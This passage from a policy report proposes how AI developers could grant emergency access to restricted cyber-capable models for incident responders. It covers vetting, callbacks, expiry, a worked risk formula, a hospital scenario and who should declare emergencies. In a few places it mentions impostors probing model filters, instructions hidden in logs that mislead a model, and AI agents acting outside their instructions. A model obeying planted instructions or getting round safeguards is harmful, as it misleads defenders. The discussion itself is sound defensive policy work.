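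Independent researchers can't get the higher access tiers on their own. This can exclude the person who knows the attacked software best, such as the volunteer who wrote it. AI developers could let an approved firm add a named outside expert for one incident, after an identity check. Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access don't currently allow this.

### The pool as a target

An attacker can steal the access that an approval grants. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that limiting powerful models to selected defenders makes those defenders high-value targets. The security of the whole programme depends on the developer, its contractors and each partner. Response firms are already attractive targets, and ENISA describes managed security providers as prime targets for cyberattacks. An intruder inside such a firm could gain access to both a restricted model and the networks of the firm's clients.

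This is a good argument against giving thousands of small companies full access they will rarely use, but a weaker one against approving a few dozen response firms, which would have far fewer accounts to protect and more skill in protecting them. Each stolen account would be worth more to an attacker, so the firms would need stricter controls than ordinary customers.

Staff turnover weakens a standing approval even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a firm registers 40 responders and 15% of them leave each year. If the developer checks the list once a year, six former employees may still have access just before the check. Checking every three months would reduce that to one or two, and linking access to the firm's staff records could remove each person on the day they leave. Turnover also affects administrators. ENISA says that relying on temporary contracts for the Reserve's staff increases turnover,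 and that training replacements takes a lot of time.

Britain's scheme deals with dormant approvals by requiring member firms to deliver incident response regularly and renew their security certificate every year. A developer could likewise let a firm's approval lapse if the firm hasn't responded to an incident in a year. That would be unfair to a hospital that had its own approval but hadn't been attacked, so the hospital could keep its approval by completing an exercise.

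The developer can reduce the risk further by vetting a firm fully but leaving the dangerous capabilities off until there is an incident. Level 1 help would stay on, because responders need it to detect an attack. To turn on the rest, a registered person at the firm would contact the developer, which would confirm the request with a second registered person by telephone. Someone who stole the firm's key would then get little more than log analysis, and any attempt to use the disabled capabilities would stand out from the firm's ordinary requests.

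The switch may fail when somebody needs it, because the second contact may be asleep or the responders may never have used the stronger model. Practice helps with both problems. ENISA ran numerous activation exercises in 2025, and Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that this year's EU-wide exercise included the Reserve for the first time. The Reserve can also convert unused, prepaid response services into training or exercises. A developer could let each approved firm turn on its full access once or twice a year for a drill on an isolated network, which would also reveal any registered contacts who had left or changed their number.

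## What would an emergency grant look like, step by step?

Standing approval will not cover every defender, so developers also need a way to handle a request from an organisation they have never vetted. The nine-step scheme below combines established controls on emergency computer accounts with the precedents from drug law and the lessons of past abuse. No developer is known to run it, and its time limits are suggestions.

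### What companies do for their own staff

Many companies already give employees emergency access to sensitive systems. Some use just-in-time access, which gives an employee special permission only when a task requires it, and only briefly. Others use break-glass overrides like the Norwegian hospital's. Google Cloud recommends temporary permission for people who only occasionally need a sensitive resource, and advises companies to record each user's reason for access.

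NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, allows an organisation to create an emergency account in a crisis without its usual authorization process. The account should switch off automatically after a fixed period, rather than stay open until an administrator closes it. NIST also lists emergency accounts among the types that an organisation may want to prohibit because of the risk.

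An AI developer has a harder problem than a hospital with break-glass access, because the hospital already employs the doctor who uses it, while the developer may know nothing about the caller. NIST allows systems to create accounts on the spot for unknown users, but expects the organisation to have arranged beforehand who can confirm what those users may do. Before the first call, a developer would similarly need a staffed telephone line, written criteria and a list of bodies that can vouch for victims.

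Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, doubts that defenders should count on such schemes: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." That is good advice for any company with Hugging Face's staff and hardware. But emergency grants are mainly for organisations like small hospitals, which probably won't have a tested model.

### Steps 1 and 2: the request and the evidence

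In step 1, the requester calls a number that the developer has published in advance. The line must work at night and must not depend on the victim's email or login. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, not counting holidays.

The requester names the organisation, the affected systems, the person in charge and the task. The developer should ask the requester to give the reason in their own words, rather than offering a list of standard reasons as the Norwegian hospital did.

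In step 2, the caller provides evidence of identity and of the attack. For identity, Anthropic already asks applicants to its access programme for sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory. It warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An emergency desk could apply the same standard, but its staff should look up the organisation themselves instead of following a link from the caller.

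Evidence of the attack is less reliable. A requester can send an alert, a suspicious file or part of a log, but an impostor can steal these from a real victim or make them up. Genuine evidence can also look false. Lee reports that Hugging Face's logs contained AI agents' monologues, along with test code that looked like rootkits, malware that hides an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the test code from real rootkits. A reviewer who distrusted strange logs might have denied Hugging Face access.

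Some services confirm a customer's identity by asking them to post a code on their own website. That would be a poor test here, because an intruder who controls the victim's systems could post the code too.

### Steps 3 and 4: the callback and the second opinion

In step 3, the developer finds a telephone number for the organisation independently, as US pharmacists do when they don't know a doctor, and speaks to someone other than the requester. It asks that person whether there is an attack, whether the requester acts for the organisation, and which systems the requester may work on. Many organisations run their telephones over the same network as their computers, and an intruder may be able to intercept the call, so the developer needs a second way to reach the organisation, such as a mobile number held by its regulator or insurer.

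Step 4 adds a second approver or someone to vouch for the caller. NIST describes two-person control, which requires two authorised people to approve an action, as a defence against insiders. It suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A second member of the developer's staff can stop a colleague who has taken a bribe or panicked, but both will usually have the same information about the caller.

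An outside organization can add information by vouching for the request, with its own access at stake. A national cyber agency or a sector's security network may know the victim and have its own contacts there.

NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. The scheme therefore requires a second opinion only for the more dangerous kinds of help.

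### Step 5: the narrowest scope that will do

The developer now decides how much to allow.

| Level of need | What an unvetted requester can get | Checks needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: reading attack artefacts | Written explanations for up to four hours | Steps 1 and 2, with the callback to follow at once |
| Level 2: reproducing a flaw | The result of a test that the developer runs on its own servers | Callback, second approver and voucher |
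| Level 3: acting on live systems | Nothing directly; the developer refers the victim to a vetted firm | Standing approval |

Level 1 can start before the callback because it gives an impostor little that they couldn't get from a downloaded model. Level 3 is too dangerous to offer on the basis of a few phone calls, so victims who can't find an available vetted firm will have to manage without it.

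*The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) gives a further reason to limit a model's tools as well as its answers. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a large cybersecurity business, argues that testing a model alone understates the danger, which also depends on the model's tools and its freedom to act. By the same reasoning, a model that can only write text is safer to lend than the same model with a command line.

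Even text-only access carries some risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how far different kinds of access expose a model to misuse. It gives the simplest kind, sending questions and reading answers, a high rating for helping someone bypass safeguards. The ratings are described as only indicative and were written for outside evaluators who test models. But an impostor could also use an emergency session to look for gaps in the filters, which is a good reason to keep even Level 1 sessions short.

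### A filter for forensic work

A more accurate filter could make many Level 1 grants unnecessary. It can judge what the model is about to produce, even if it may never be able to tell a responder from an attacker. A safety classifier tuned for forensic work would accept thousands of hostile commands as input and check the model's answer. It would allow a decoded script, a timeline or a list of addresses to block, but would stop a working exploit or a script rewritten so that antivirus software no longer recognises it.

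Some questions would remain difficult, such as why antivirus software caught one file and missed another. A responder may want the answer, but a malware author would find it just as useful. A developer could answer such questions only for vetted users.

No developer appears to offer a separate filter of this kind. In April 2026, OpenAI took a related approach and trained a variant of GPT-5.4 to be more permissive about defensive work. The trade publication TechInformed reported that users could reverse engineer compiled programs with it, and that OpenAI at first limited it to vetted users, partly because it feared misuse. A forensic filter would allow much less than that model did, so a developer could offer it to many more people.

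The developer could test the filter on logs from past incidents, after removing any passwords, and count how many genuine requests it blocked and how many harmful answers testers could get past it. The developer should also test for hidden instructions in the logs. Hurel and colleagues point out that outside material can carry such instructions to a model that reads it through its tools. If the model has no tools in a forensic session, a planted instruction might cause it to write a false explanation but could not make it run a command.

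### Findings without access

The developer's own staff could also run the model for the victim. The victim would send its artefacts, and the staff would return only findings, such as how the intruder got in and which accounts to disable. An impostor could not then steer the model.

Anthropic's programme includes a partial precedent called constrained products. These are defensive tools that an approved company builds on Claude for its customers, who cannot direct the model or see its raw output. An emergency version might be a web page where a victim uploads a file and receives a report.

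OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges leading AI companies to give hands-on support to defenders, especially those who protect critical infrastructure on small budgets. The company's $1 billion commitment to frontline defenders includes technical support. Neither document promises log analysis at any hour for an organisation that the provider has not worked with before.

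With this approach, the victim gives up the privacy that Hugging Face valued in running its own model. The developer's staff will not know which servers run the payroll or the operating theatres. They could also be unknowingly helping a thief who submitted stolen logs, so the findings should identify the affected accounts but leave out the passwords, which the real owner can revoke without seeing.

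### Steps 6 and 7: monitoring and expiry

Step 6 is to monitor the session. NIST recommends watching for unusual use, such as activity at odd hours or from unfamiliar places. Activity at odd hours is normal during an attack, so the developer needs other warning signs. These might include questions about a system that isn't on the agreed list, a login from a second device, or a request for help avoiding detection.

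NIST expects organisations to disable an account within a set time if they have reliable evidence that its user intends harm or that an adversary is acting through the user. If the evidence is weaker, the developer should not lock out a responder who may be genuine. It could instead pause any Level 2 work, keep the forensic filter running and call the victim's contact again.

In step 7, access ends automatically. A Level 1 session lasts up to four hours, and each renewal requires another call to the victim's contact. The grant ends for good after three days. The victim should apply for ordinary access on the first day. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, so an answer should arrive before the emergency access runs out. Expiry has to cover login sessions and API keys as well as the account, or a thief could keep using stolen ones.

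### Steps 8 and 9: the report and the review

In step 8, as in expanded access, the paperwork comes afterwards. Within five working days, the victim sends a written report on what it did with the model's answers, who saw them and whether the attack was real. The developer compares the report with its own log.

In step 9, someone who did not approve the grant reviews it. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on managing the accounts and keys that software uses, recommends using this review to record the user's actions, confirm the reason and decide whether to destroy or reissue the credential. The reviewer should also ask whether the ordinary filters should have allowed the work, because if so, the developer has found a fault in them.

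NHIMG warns that an organisation that uses emergency access routinely has in effect recreated permanent access. An organisation that needs a second grant within a year should therefore have to apply for standing approval.

Penalties should depend on intent. If someone made up an emergency, the developer would ban them, report them to the police and warn other developers. A victim that files no report would get no further grants. An honest false alarm should carry no penalty, because an analyst who fears one may call too late. The terms should also forbid the victim and any firm working for it from advertising the grant as an endorsement.

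### When is a grant worth the risk?

A developer can compare the two possible mistakes with a simple rule. Let q be the probability that the requester is genuine, L the loss that access would avert for a genuine victim, and H the harm that access would let an impostor add. The developer should grant access if

qL > (1 − q)H

The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is the expected harm. Solving for q gives a minimum of H / (H + L).

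L and H count only what the restricted model adds to what people can already do with open-weight models. The two baselines can differ, because a criminal may have had weeks to set up an open model, while a hospital under attack may have no computer suitable for running one. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes attackers exploiting increasingly available open-weight models while defenders use frontier models to stay ahead. If open models keep improving, H will fall for any given capability, and a restriction that made sense when it was introduced may protect almost nobody six months later.

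Suppose full access would save a genuine victim $200,000 and let an impostor do $5 million of harm (both figures are invented). The developer should then grant access only if q, the probability that the requester is genuine, is above 96%.

Suppose 80% of requests are genuine, which is odds of four to one. The rule requires odds of H to L, or 25 to one, so the evidence must multiply the odds by 25 / 4, or 6.25. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often genuine requesters produce the evidence than impostors do. If 95% of genuine requesters pass the callback, the callback is strong enough only if at most about 15% of impostors also pass.

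Using several checks helps only if an impostor who passes one might still fail another. Two independent checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which is enough here. If both rely on the same hacked mailbox, an impostor who passes one will also pass the other, so the combined ratio stays at 3.

Narrowing the scope of a grant can help more than gathering evidence. If a narrower grant cuts H to $500,000 and still saves the victim $200,000, the minimum for q falls to 71%. Because 80% of requests are genuine, q already exceeds that minimum, so the developer could in principle agree before making any calls. The table adds a third option, written explanations only, which saves the victim somewhat less.

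| Option | L | H | Minimum q | Expected net result at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $200,000 | $5 million | 96% | –$840,000 |
| Narrower access | $200,000 | $500,000 | 71% | +$60,000 |
| Explanations only | $150,000 | $20,000 | 12% | +$116,000 |

Narrower access passes the test when q is 80%, but explanations alone give a better result. Moving from explanations to narrower access saves a genuine victim another $50,000 but lets an impostor do another $480,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile only if q is above about 91%. A callback that 95% of genuine requesters and 10% of impostors pass would raise q from 80% to about 97%. This supports offering explanations at once and anything more only after the callback.

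### What the rule leaves out

Nobody has published reliable values for q, L or H. A developer could measure part of what it needs by hiring people to pose as victims and counting how many get through. It would need many of them, because if two out of 20 succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and the callback in the example works only if the rate is below 15%.

Comparing average losses can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. A certain loss of $5 million and a 1% chance of losing $500 million have the same expected value, but a developer may reasonably refuse the second. Some capabilities should therefore stay off no matter how convincing the caller is. Anthropic prohibits physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier, and an emergency shouldn't change that.

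Attackers will adapt once they know the scheme exists. If the genuine share of requests falls from 80% to 50%, the evidence for full access in the example needs a likelihood ratio of 25 instead of 6.25. Impostors can also keep trying, and one with a 10% chance of success on each call has about a 41% chance of getting through at least once in five calls. So the developer has to link repeated attempts, including those made under different names.

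The rule also counts a dollar lost by a stranger the same as a dollar lost by the victim, although only the victim asked for help. A developer that wants to protect strangers more can count H double. In the example, the minimum for narrower access would then rise from 71% to 83%.

### A hospital on a Saturday night

A hypothetical county hospital in the United States has no standing approval, no local model and one IT analyst on duty. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, an alert shows that someone is deleting backups. The analyst disconnects the backup server at 2:14 and finds a long encoded script on it. At 2:22, an ordinary commercial model refuses to decode the script.

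At 2:26, the analyst calls the developer's emergency line from a personal phone, using a number from the hospital's printed response plan. The developer finds the hospital in a public register and opens a Level 1 session at 2:34. That is 24 minutes after the alert, slightly less than the average breakout time CrowdStrike measured. But the intruder was inside before the alert and may already have reached other machines.

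Meanwhile, a second member of the developer's staff calls the switchboard number listed in the register. The operator connects the call to the administrator on duty, who confirms at 2:49 that the attack is real and that the analyst works there. An impostor would have been able to get explanations for 15 minutes before the developer found out.

By 2:41 the analyst has learned from the model that the script downloads a program at every restart and logs in with a senior administrator's account. The analyst disables the account, blocks the download address and searches for the same start-up entry on other machines. By 3:20 the analyst has found it on three more. Two can go offline immediately. The third feeds the monitors in intensive care, so the analyst asks the doctors on duty before touching it.

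By 4:05 the hospital suspects from its logs that the intruder came in through the gateway that staff use to work from home. The manufacturer has issued a patch, but the hospital wants to know whether it stops this attack. None of the vetted response firms it has called can start before 9:00, so the hospital asks the developer for Level 2 help. The hospital belongs to the security network for US public bodies, which vouches for it, and two of the developer's staff approve the request at 4:25.

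The developer tests the flaw on its own copy of the gateway software. At 5:40 it reports that the exploit works on the old version and fails on the patched one. The hospital never receives the exploit, which could be used to attack the many other hospitals that may use the same gateway without the patch.

At 5:50 the hospital asks for an agent to reset 2,000 passwords across its network. The developer refuses because this is Level 3 work, so the analyst starts resetting the most important accounts with the hospital's existing tools. The Level 1 session expires at 6:34, and the developer renews it after another call to the administrator. When a vetted firm takes over at 9:00 with its own access, the developer closes the hospital's session. The hospital's report is due the following Friday.

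Some of these times are optimistic. The developer may not have a copy of the gateway software, in which case the hospital would have to keep the gateway closed until the firm arrived. The logs may also contain patient data that the hospital can't send to another company without a contract. Standard terms, agreed in advance through the network that vouched for the hospital, could solve that problem.

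### What the controls miss

Past exceptions have failed through false emergencies, routine use, publicity and diversion to the wrong people. The table shows which of these failures each control mainly addresses.

| Control | Failure it mainly addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published channel | False emergencies | A caller with accurate, stolen details |
| 2. Evidence | False emergencies | Real logs stolen from another victim |
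| 3. Callback | False emergencies, diversion | An intruder who controls the telephones |
| 4. Second approver or voucher | False emergencies, routine use | A voucher who has been fooled too |
| 5. Narrow scope | False emergencies, diversion | Answers that help both sides |
| 6. Monitoring | Diversion | An impostor who asks only ordinary questions |
| 7. Automatic expiry | Routine use, diversion | Harm done in the first few hours |
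| 8. Written report | Routine use | A plausible but false account |
| 9. Review and sanctions | Routine use, publicity | Criminals whom nobody can identify |

Publicity is probably the least harmful of these failures, and it gets the least attention. Only a contract term and the threat of losing access are there to prevent it.

A dishonest hospital employee is a bigger gap, because they could pass every check during a real attack and then use the answers for something else. The grant's narrow scope limits what they can get, and the later review might reveal questions unrelated to the incident.

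Requests would also back up if many organisations called at once. If each request takes 15 minutes of one person's time, two people can handle eight an hour. A flaw in widely used software could produce 1,000 requests in a night, and the last caller would wait more than five days.

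## Who should declare an emergency and check the exceptions?

The attacks of late 2026 suggest that a backlog of emergency requests could form quickly. In the first 16 days of October 2026, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. If each October report had led to a request for emergency access and a 45-minute review, the reviews would have taken about 39 staff hours a day.

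Two reviewers on duty around the clock provide 48 staff hours a day, about nine more than they would need on average. But attacks come in bursts, and if 100 extra requests arrived in one night, clearing the backlog would take about eight days. The workload could be lower than these figures suggest, because many breached organisations would never ask for a restricted model and some report a breach long after the attacker has gone. It could also be higher, because the figures cover only one country and a developer would take calls from many.

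The NCSC's November report fits the same trend. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). OpenAI expects such attacks to become far more widespread within months, according to its open letter on cyber defence.

### Terms of a class-wide authorization

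A class-wide authorization would replace thousands of separate reviews with one decision, but no developer or government appears to have such a scheme for AI cyber capabilities. A workable scheme would need to specify what triggers the authorization, who is eligible, which uses are permitted and how it ends.

The trigger for declaring an emergency should be a specific campaign, such as attackers exploiting one new flaw in software that thousands of companies use. The decision-maker should also have to find that reviewers can no longer handle requests one by one, and that the restricted model would help victims more than a model they could download. A general rise in attacks should not count, because it may last for years, and an exception that long would amount to a looser ordinary policy. Faster standing approval and more accurate filters would be better responses to a general rise.

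Eligible organisations should come from lists that exist before the attack, such as lists of approved response firms, registered utilities and public hospitals. If companies could join by declaring themselves eligible, impostors would join too, much as dubious sellers got onto the FDA's list of antibody tests. Even an accurate list will include some organisations with intruders in their systems. MS-ISAC, the network for US public bodies, served 19,000 members until 2025, according to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2026). If intruders controlled accounts at one in 100 of those members (an invented rate), opening access to all of them would give intruders at about 190 organisations access too.

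The permitted uses must therefore be narrow. As with a single grant, members could get Level 1 explanations but no Level 3 access. For Level 2, the developer could build one test for the flaw and run it for everyone, telling each organisation only whether its version or patch is vulnerable. This would take much less work than building a separate test for each organisation.

Staff would still have to check who was calling. Finding an organisation on a list and ringing its registered contact might take five minutes, so 1,000 requests would need about 83 staff hours instead of 750.

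The authorization could last 14 days, which should give most victims time to apply for ordinary access. It could be renewed once if the original reasons still hold. It should end early if a patch has removed most of the need or if too many impostors are getting through. The developer could cut off one suspicious user without ending access for the others. When the authorization ends, responders still dealing with an attack should get a few more days, just as patients can continue a treatment after the FDA revokes its authorization.

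### The US power to declare a "significant incident"

The United States already has a legal way to declare a cyber emergency. The Cyber Response and Recovery Act of November 2021, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, lets the homeland security secretary declare a "significant incident" after consulting the National Cyber Director. A significant incident is an incident, or a group of related incidents, that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. The secretary can declare one only if it has already happened or is imminent, and if the resources otherwise available are likely to be insufficient.

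A declaration puts the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, in charge of coordinating the technical response. It also gives access to a special fund, which can pay for malware analysis, searches for intruders, replacement hardware and contract staff. Both public bodies and private companies can receive this help.

None of these powers lets the secretary order a developer to open a restricted model, but the secretary may sign standby contracts with responders before an incident. Under the existing law, the government could give those contracts to firms that have standing approval from a developer, which would create a pool of responders who could use restricted models to help victims.

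A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it as often as necessary. The secretary must publish it within 72 hours without naming any affected company, notify Congress immediately and send a full report within 180 days. An AI scheme could copy the rules on publication, but 120 days is too long for access to dangerous capabilities. The secretary cannot delegate the power to make a declaration, which prevents a junior official from making one by mistake. An AI scheme should not copy this ban, because nobody could act if the secretary were unavailable or unwilling.

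The power seems to have gone unused, at least until autumn 2025. Congress gave the fund $20 million for each year, of which $50,000 goes to an inspector general. Budget records in OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) show $19.95 million left from the 2022 money at the start of fiscal year 2026, which is everything except the inspector general's share, and the same amount left from the 2024 money. These balances may be estimates, and a secretary could declare an incident without spending anything. But a secretary who had declared that other resources were insufficient would have had little reason to leave the fund untouched.

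The law would not clearly cover the late-2026 attacks either. It requires a specific incident or a group of related incidents, and attacks by hundreds of unrelated criminals using similar tools may not qualify. The powers expire in November 2028, according to the U.S. Code. If Congress renews them, it could add terms on AI access.

### Access that disappeared overnight

Governments can also take access away from defenders. On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Officials feared that adversaries could exploit a possible way around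 the model's safeguards.

The defenders who had Mythos 5 lost access to it along with everyone else. They could still use other models, and ten days later OpenAI launched a programme that let approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 in services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). An order covering every American developer would have left these defenders with far fewer options.

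The suspension lasted less than five weeks for Fable 5. Anthropic announced the model's return in *Redeploying Fable 5*, and Hugging Face's responders were trying to use it by mid-July. Tensions had eased after a meeting at the G7 summit in June, when Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI also mentions news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for judging the severity of flaws in AI models. It is less clear what Anthropic had to do in return, or whether the Commerce Department formally withdrew the order.

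The White House created its voluntary review of models ten days before the directive, in an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. CSIS argues that the executive branch should also be a clearinghouse that sets priorities for cyber defence and shares guidance, and says the order starts to set up this role.

A classified threshold determines which models the government's early review covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office has published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. A secret threshold would work especially badly for emergency access, because defenders could not find out in advance whether they would qualify and outsiders could not check whether officials had applied it fairly.

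In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published on October 21, OpenAI calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants defenders to have advanced AI before strong attack capabilities become widely available, and it cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for stricter standards across the industry.

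Much of this would have to happen before an attack, and it could reduce the number of emergencies. Rules for companies that host models could also cover open-weight models running on rented servers, which a developer's vetting cannot. But OpenAI sells the access it wants governments to spread. That is a reason not to let a developer decide alone when an emergency exists, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

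### Four candidates for the decision

The table compares four bodies that could decide when to open access to a whole class of users.

| Candidate | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes | Knows the model, sees only part of the attack | Sells access and may be blamed for misuse | High, because government can restrict its products |
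| Cyber agency | Hours, if it has enough staff | Sees attacks on many organisations | Little commercial interest | High |
| AI standards body | Probably days | Knows AI and security standards | Works closely with developers | High |
| Independent panel | Hours if members are on call, otherwise days | Depends on its members | Members may work for security firms | Lowest, if members have fixed terms |

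A developer can act fastest because it controls the safeguards and sees requests arrive. It knows much less about organisations that haven't contacted it. It is also easy to pressure, as the June directive showed. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and that a shared standard would make pressure easier to resist.

A cyber agency is better placed to recognise that many separate victims face the same campaign. CISA can also order federal agencies to fix a flaw, as it did a week before Gottumukkala (2026) testified to Congress on its behalf in February. But Gottumukkala warned that a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding would strain and delay its cyber response. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term, and that the homeland security secretary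 has suggested adding back 600 staff after deep cuts.

MS-ISAC's recent history shows how politics can affect this kind of work. The network gave its members free monitoring until 2025, when the homeland security department ended federal support on the grounds that the work no longer served White House priorities. MS-ISAC then had to charge for membership. This account comes from a letter by Warner, a Democratic senator criticising a Republican administration. Senate Democrats (2026) had also complained in May that the administration had no effective plan for coordinating the response to AI-enabled hacking. Even if both letters are exaggerated, a defender couldn't rely on an agency whose funding and priorities may change within a year.

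The US AI standards body, part of NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes a similar role for the body, working with industry on standards and response frameworks. This experience would help it write criteria for an emergency, but not necessarily apply them outside working hours. The body is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June directive.

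An independent panel could resist pressure better, especially if its members were barred from working for a developer. But it would rely on others for information about an attack, and a panel that met weekly, like Janssen's, would be too slow. Members on call could vote within hours, although many of the best candidates will work for security firms that would benefit from wider access.

Since no candidate does well on all four tests, it makes sense to divide the work. The standards body would publish the criteria in advance. During an attack, the cyber agency would decide whether the campaign met them, and each developer would decide whether to give responders access to its model, much as a drug company can refuse to supply a drug. The panel would review the agency's decision within three days and could recommend ending the authorization.

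If the agency didn't answer within four hours, a developer could use its existing authority to offer Level 1 help to the whole class for 72 hours. Level 2 help would wait for the agency or, if the agency could not act, for the panel's on-call members. The developer, the agency and the panel would need to practise the handover together, because an untested one could easily take longer than the attack.

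### Records, appeals and audits

RUSI asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Emergency access raises the same questions, and each participating developer could answer them with a few minimum rules.

| Measure | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Counts | Requests and grants every three months, by level of help and type of organisation |
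| Decision times | Median and slowest, in minutes |
| Refusals | Number and main reasons |
| False requests | Number found later, and how long each went unnoticed |
| Appeals | A second reviewer within an hour, then the panel |
| Audits | A random sample, plus every grant that raised an alarm |
| Victims' data | No use for training, deletion after 90 days, no victims' names in public reports |

Decision times should be measured in minutes, because the days used in the FDA's records are too coarse for an attack. Publishing refusals would provide information that drug companies don't provide about expanded access. A rise in false requests may mean that more impostors are calling or that the developer has become better at finding them, so the number should be interpreted carefully.

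The cyber agency should also have to explain its decisions, including decisions not to declare an emergency. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes something similar for private companies that carry out AI-assisted cyber operations for the US government. Officials would notify congressional committees each time they certified an AI system for this work or declined to, and give their reasons. The article also calls for logs that nobody can secretly alter. Emergency access needs these too, since a developer might otherwise delete evidence of an embarrassing mistake.

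An appeal has to be quick enough to help during an attack, but impostors can appeal too. The second reviewer should therefore look for new evidence, such as confirmation from the victim's insurer, instead of hearing the same story again. An organisation that loses access partway through an authorization should have the same right to appeal.

Audits can miss false requests if the sample is too small. Suppose 3% of 1,000 grants went to impostors. A random sample of 20 would miss all of them more than half the time, while a sample of 100 would do so about 5% of the time. Auditors also need a way to recognise a false request. They could, for example, contact each organisation a few weeks later, after it has removed any intruder from its email, and ask whether it ever requested help.

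Published figures can harm victims even without naming them. If a report says that one water company in a small state received emergency access in March, local journalists may work out which one. Developers could combine small groups or delay some figures. They should also promise not to give a victim's logs to a regulator or the police without the victim's consent or a legal order, because a hospital that fears a fine may not call for help. Deleting logs after 90 days limits the damage from a later leak, but the panel should be able to keep them longer when it suspects fraud.

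### Liability to strangers

If an impostor uses emergency access to attack another company, that company may try to sue the developer. A developer facing unlimited claims would probably refuse nearly every request, but one with complete immunity would have less reason to check callers. The law could instead protect a developer that followed the published steps, kept its logs and cut off the impostor promptly, but not one that acted recklessly. Just Security recommends stronger penalties for negligent or reckless companies in the government's programme, although the programme's work is more dangerous than explaining a victim's logs.

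Limited liability would still leave some third parties paying for damage they did not cause. The US response fund could help them recover, but only from the incident the secretary had declared, which might not include a new attack on an unrelated company. Developers could pay into a common fund for these cases. Sharing the cost of each other's mistakes would give them a reason to warn one another about impostors.

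### Responders in other countries

The June directive restricted access by nationality, even inside the United States, so it would have covered a foreign engineer repairing an American hospital's network. Few developers could check every responder's citizenship during an attack, so a developer required to do so would likely cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI has since opened its programme to more foreign defenders. In September it offered access to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI. That is about 16 a day, which would take 12 staff hours to review at 45 minutes each. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a month. This is heavy use, but the figure doesn't show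 how much of it was for incident response.

National response teams could make up the eligible class abroad and vouch for victims in their own countries. Each country's cyber agency could then ask for an authorization covering its own organizations, without waiting for the US government to notice the attack. A developer would have to choose which agencies to accept, because some governments would use the access to spy. Countries left off the list would object, with some reason. RUSI expects exclusion to push more countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

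A foreign authorization would still be of little use if the US government could cancel it the same day. The US government could agree in advance that listed allied teams already responding to an attack would keep access for 72 hours after any new restriction. The hard case would be a restriction the government imposed because the model's own safeguards had failed, which is roughly what officials feared in June.
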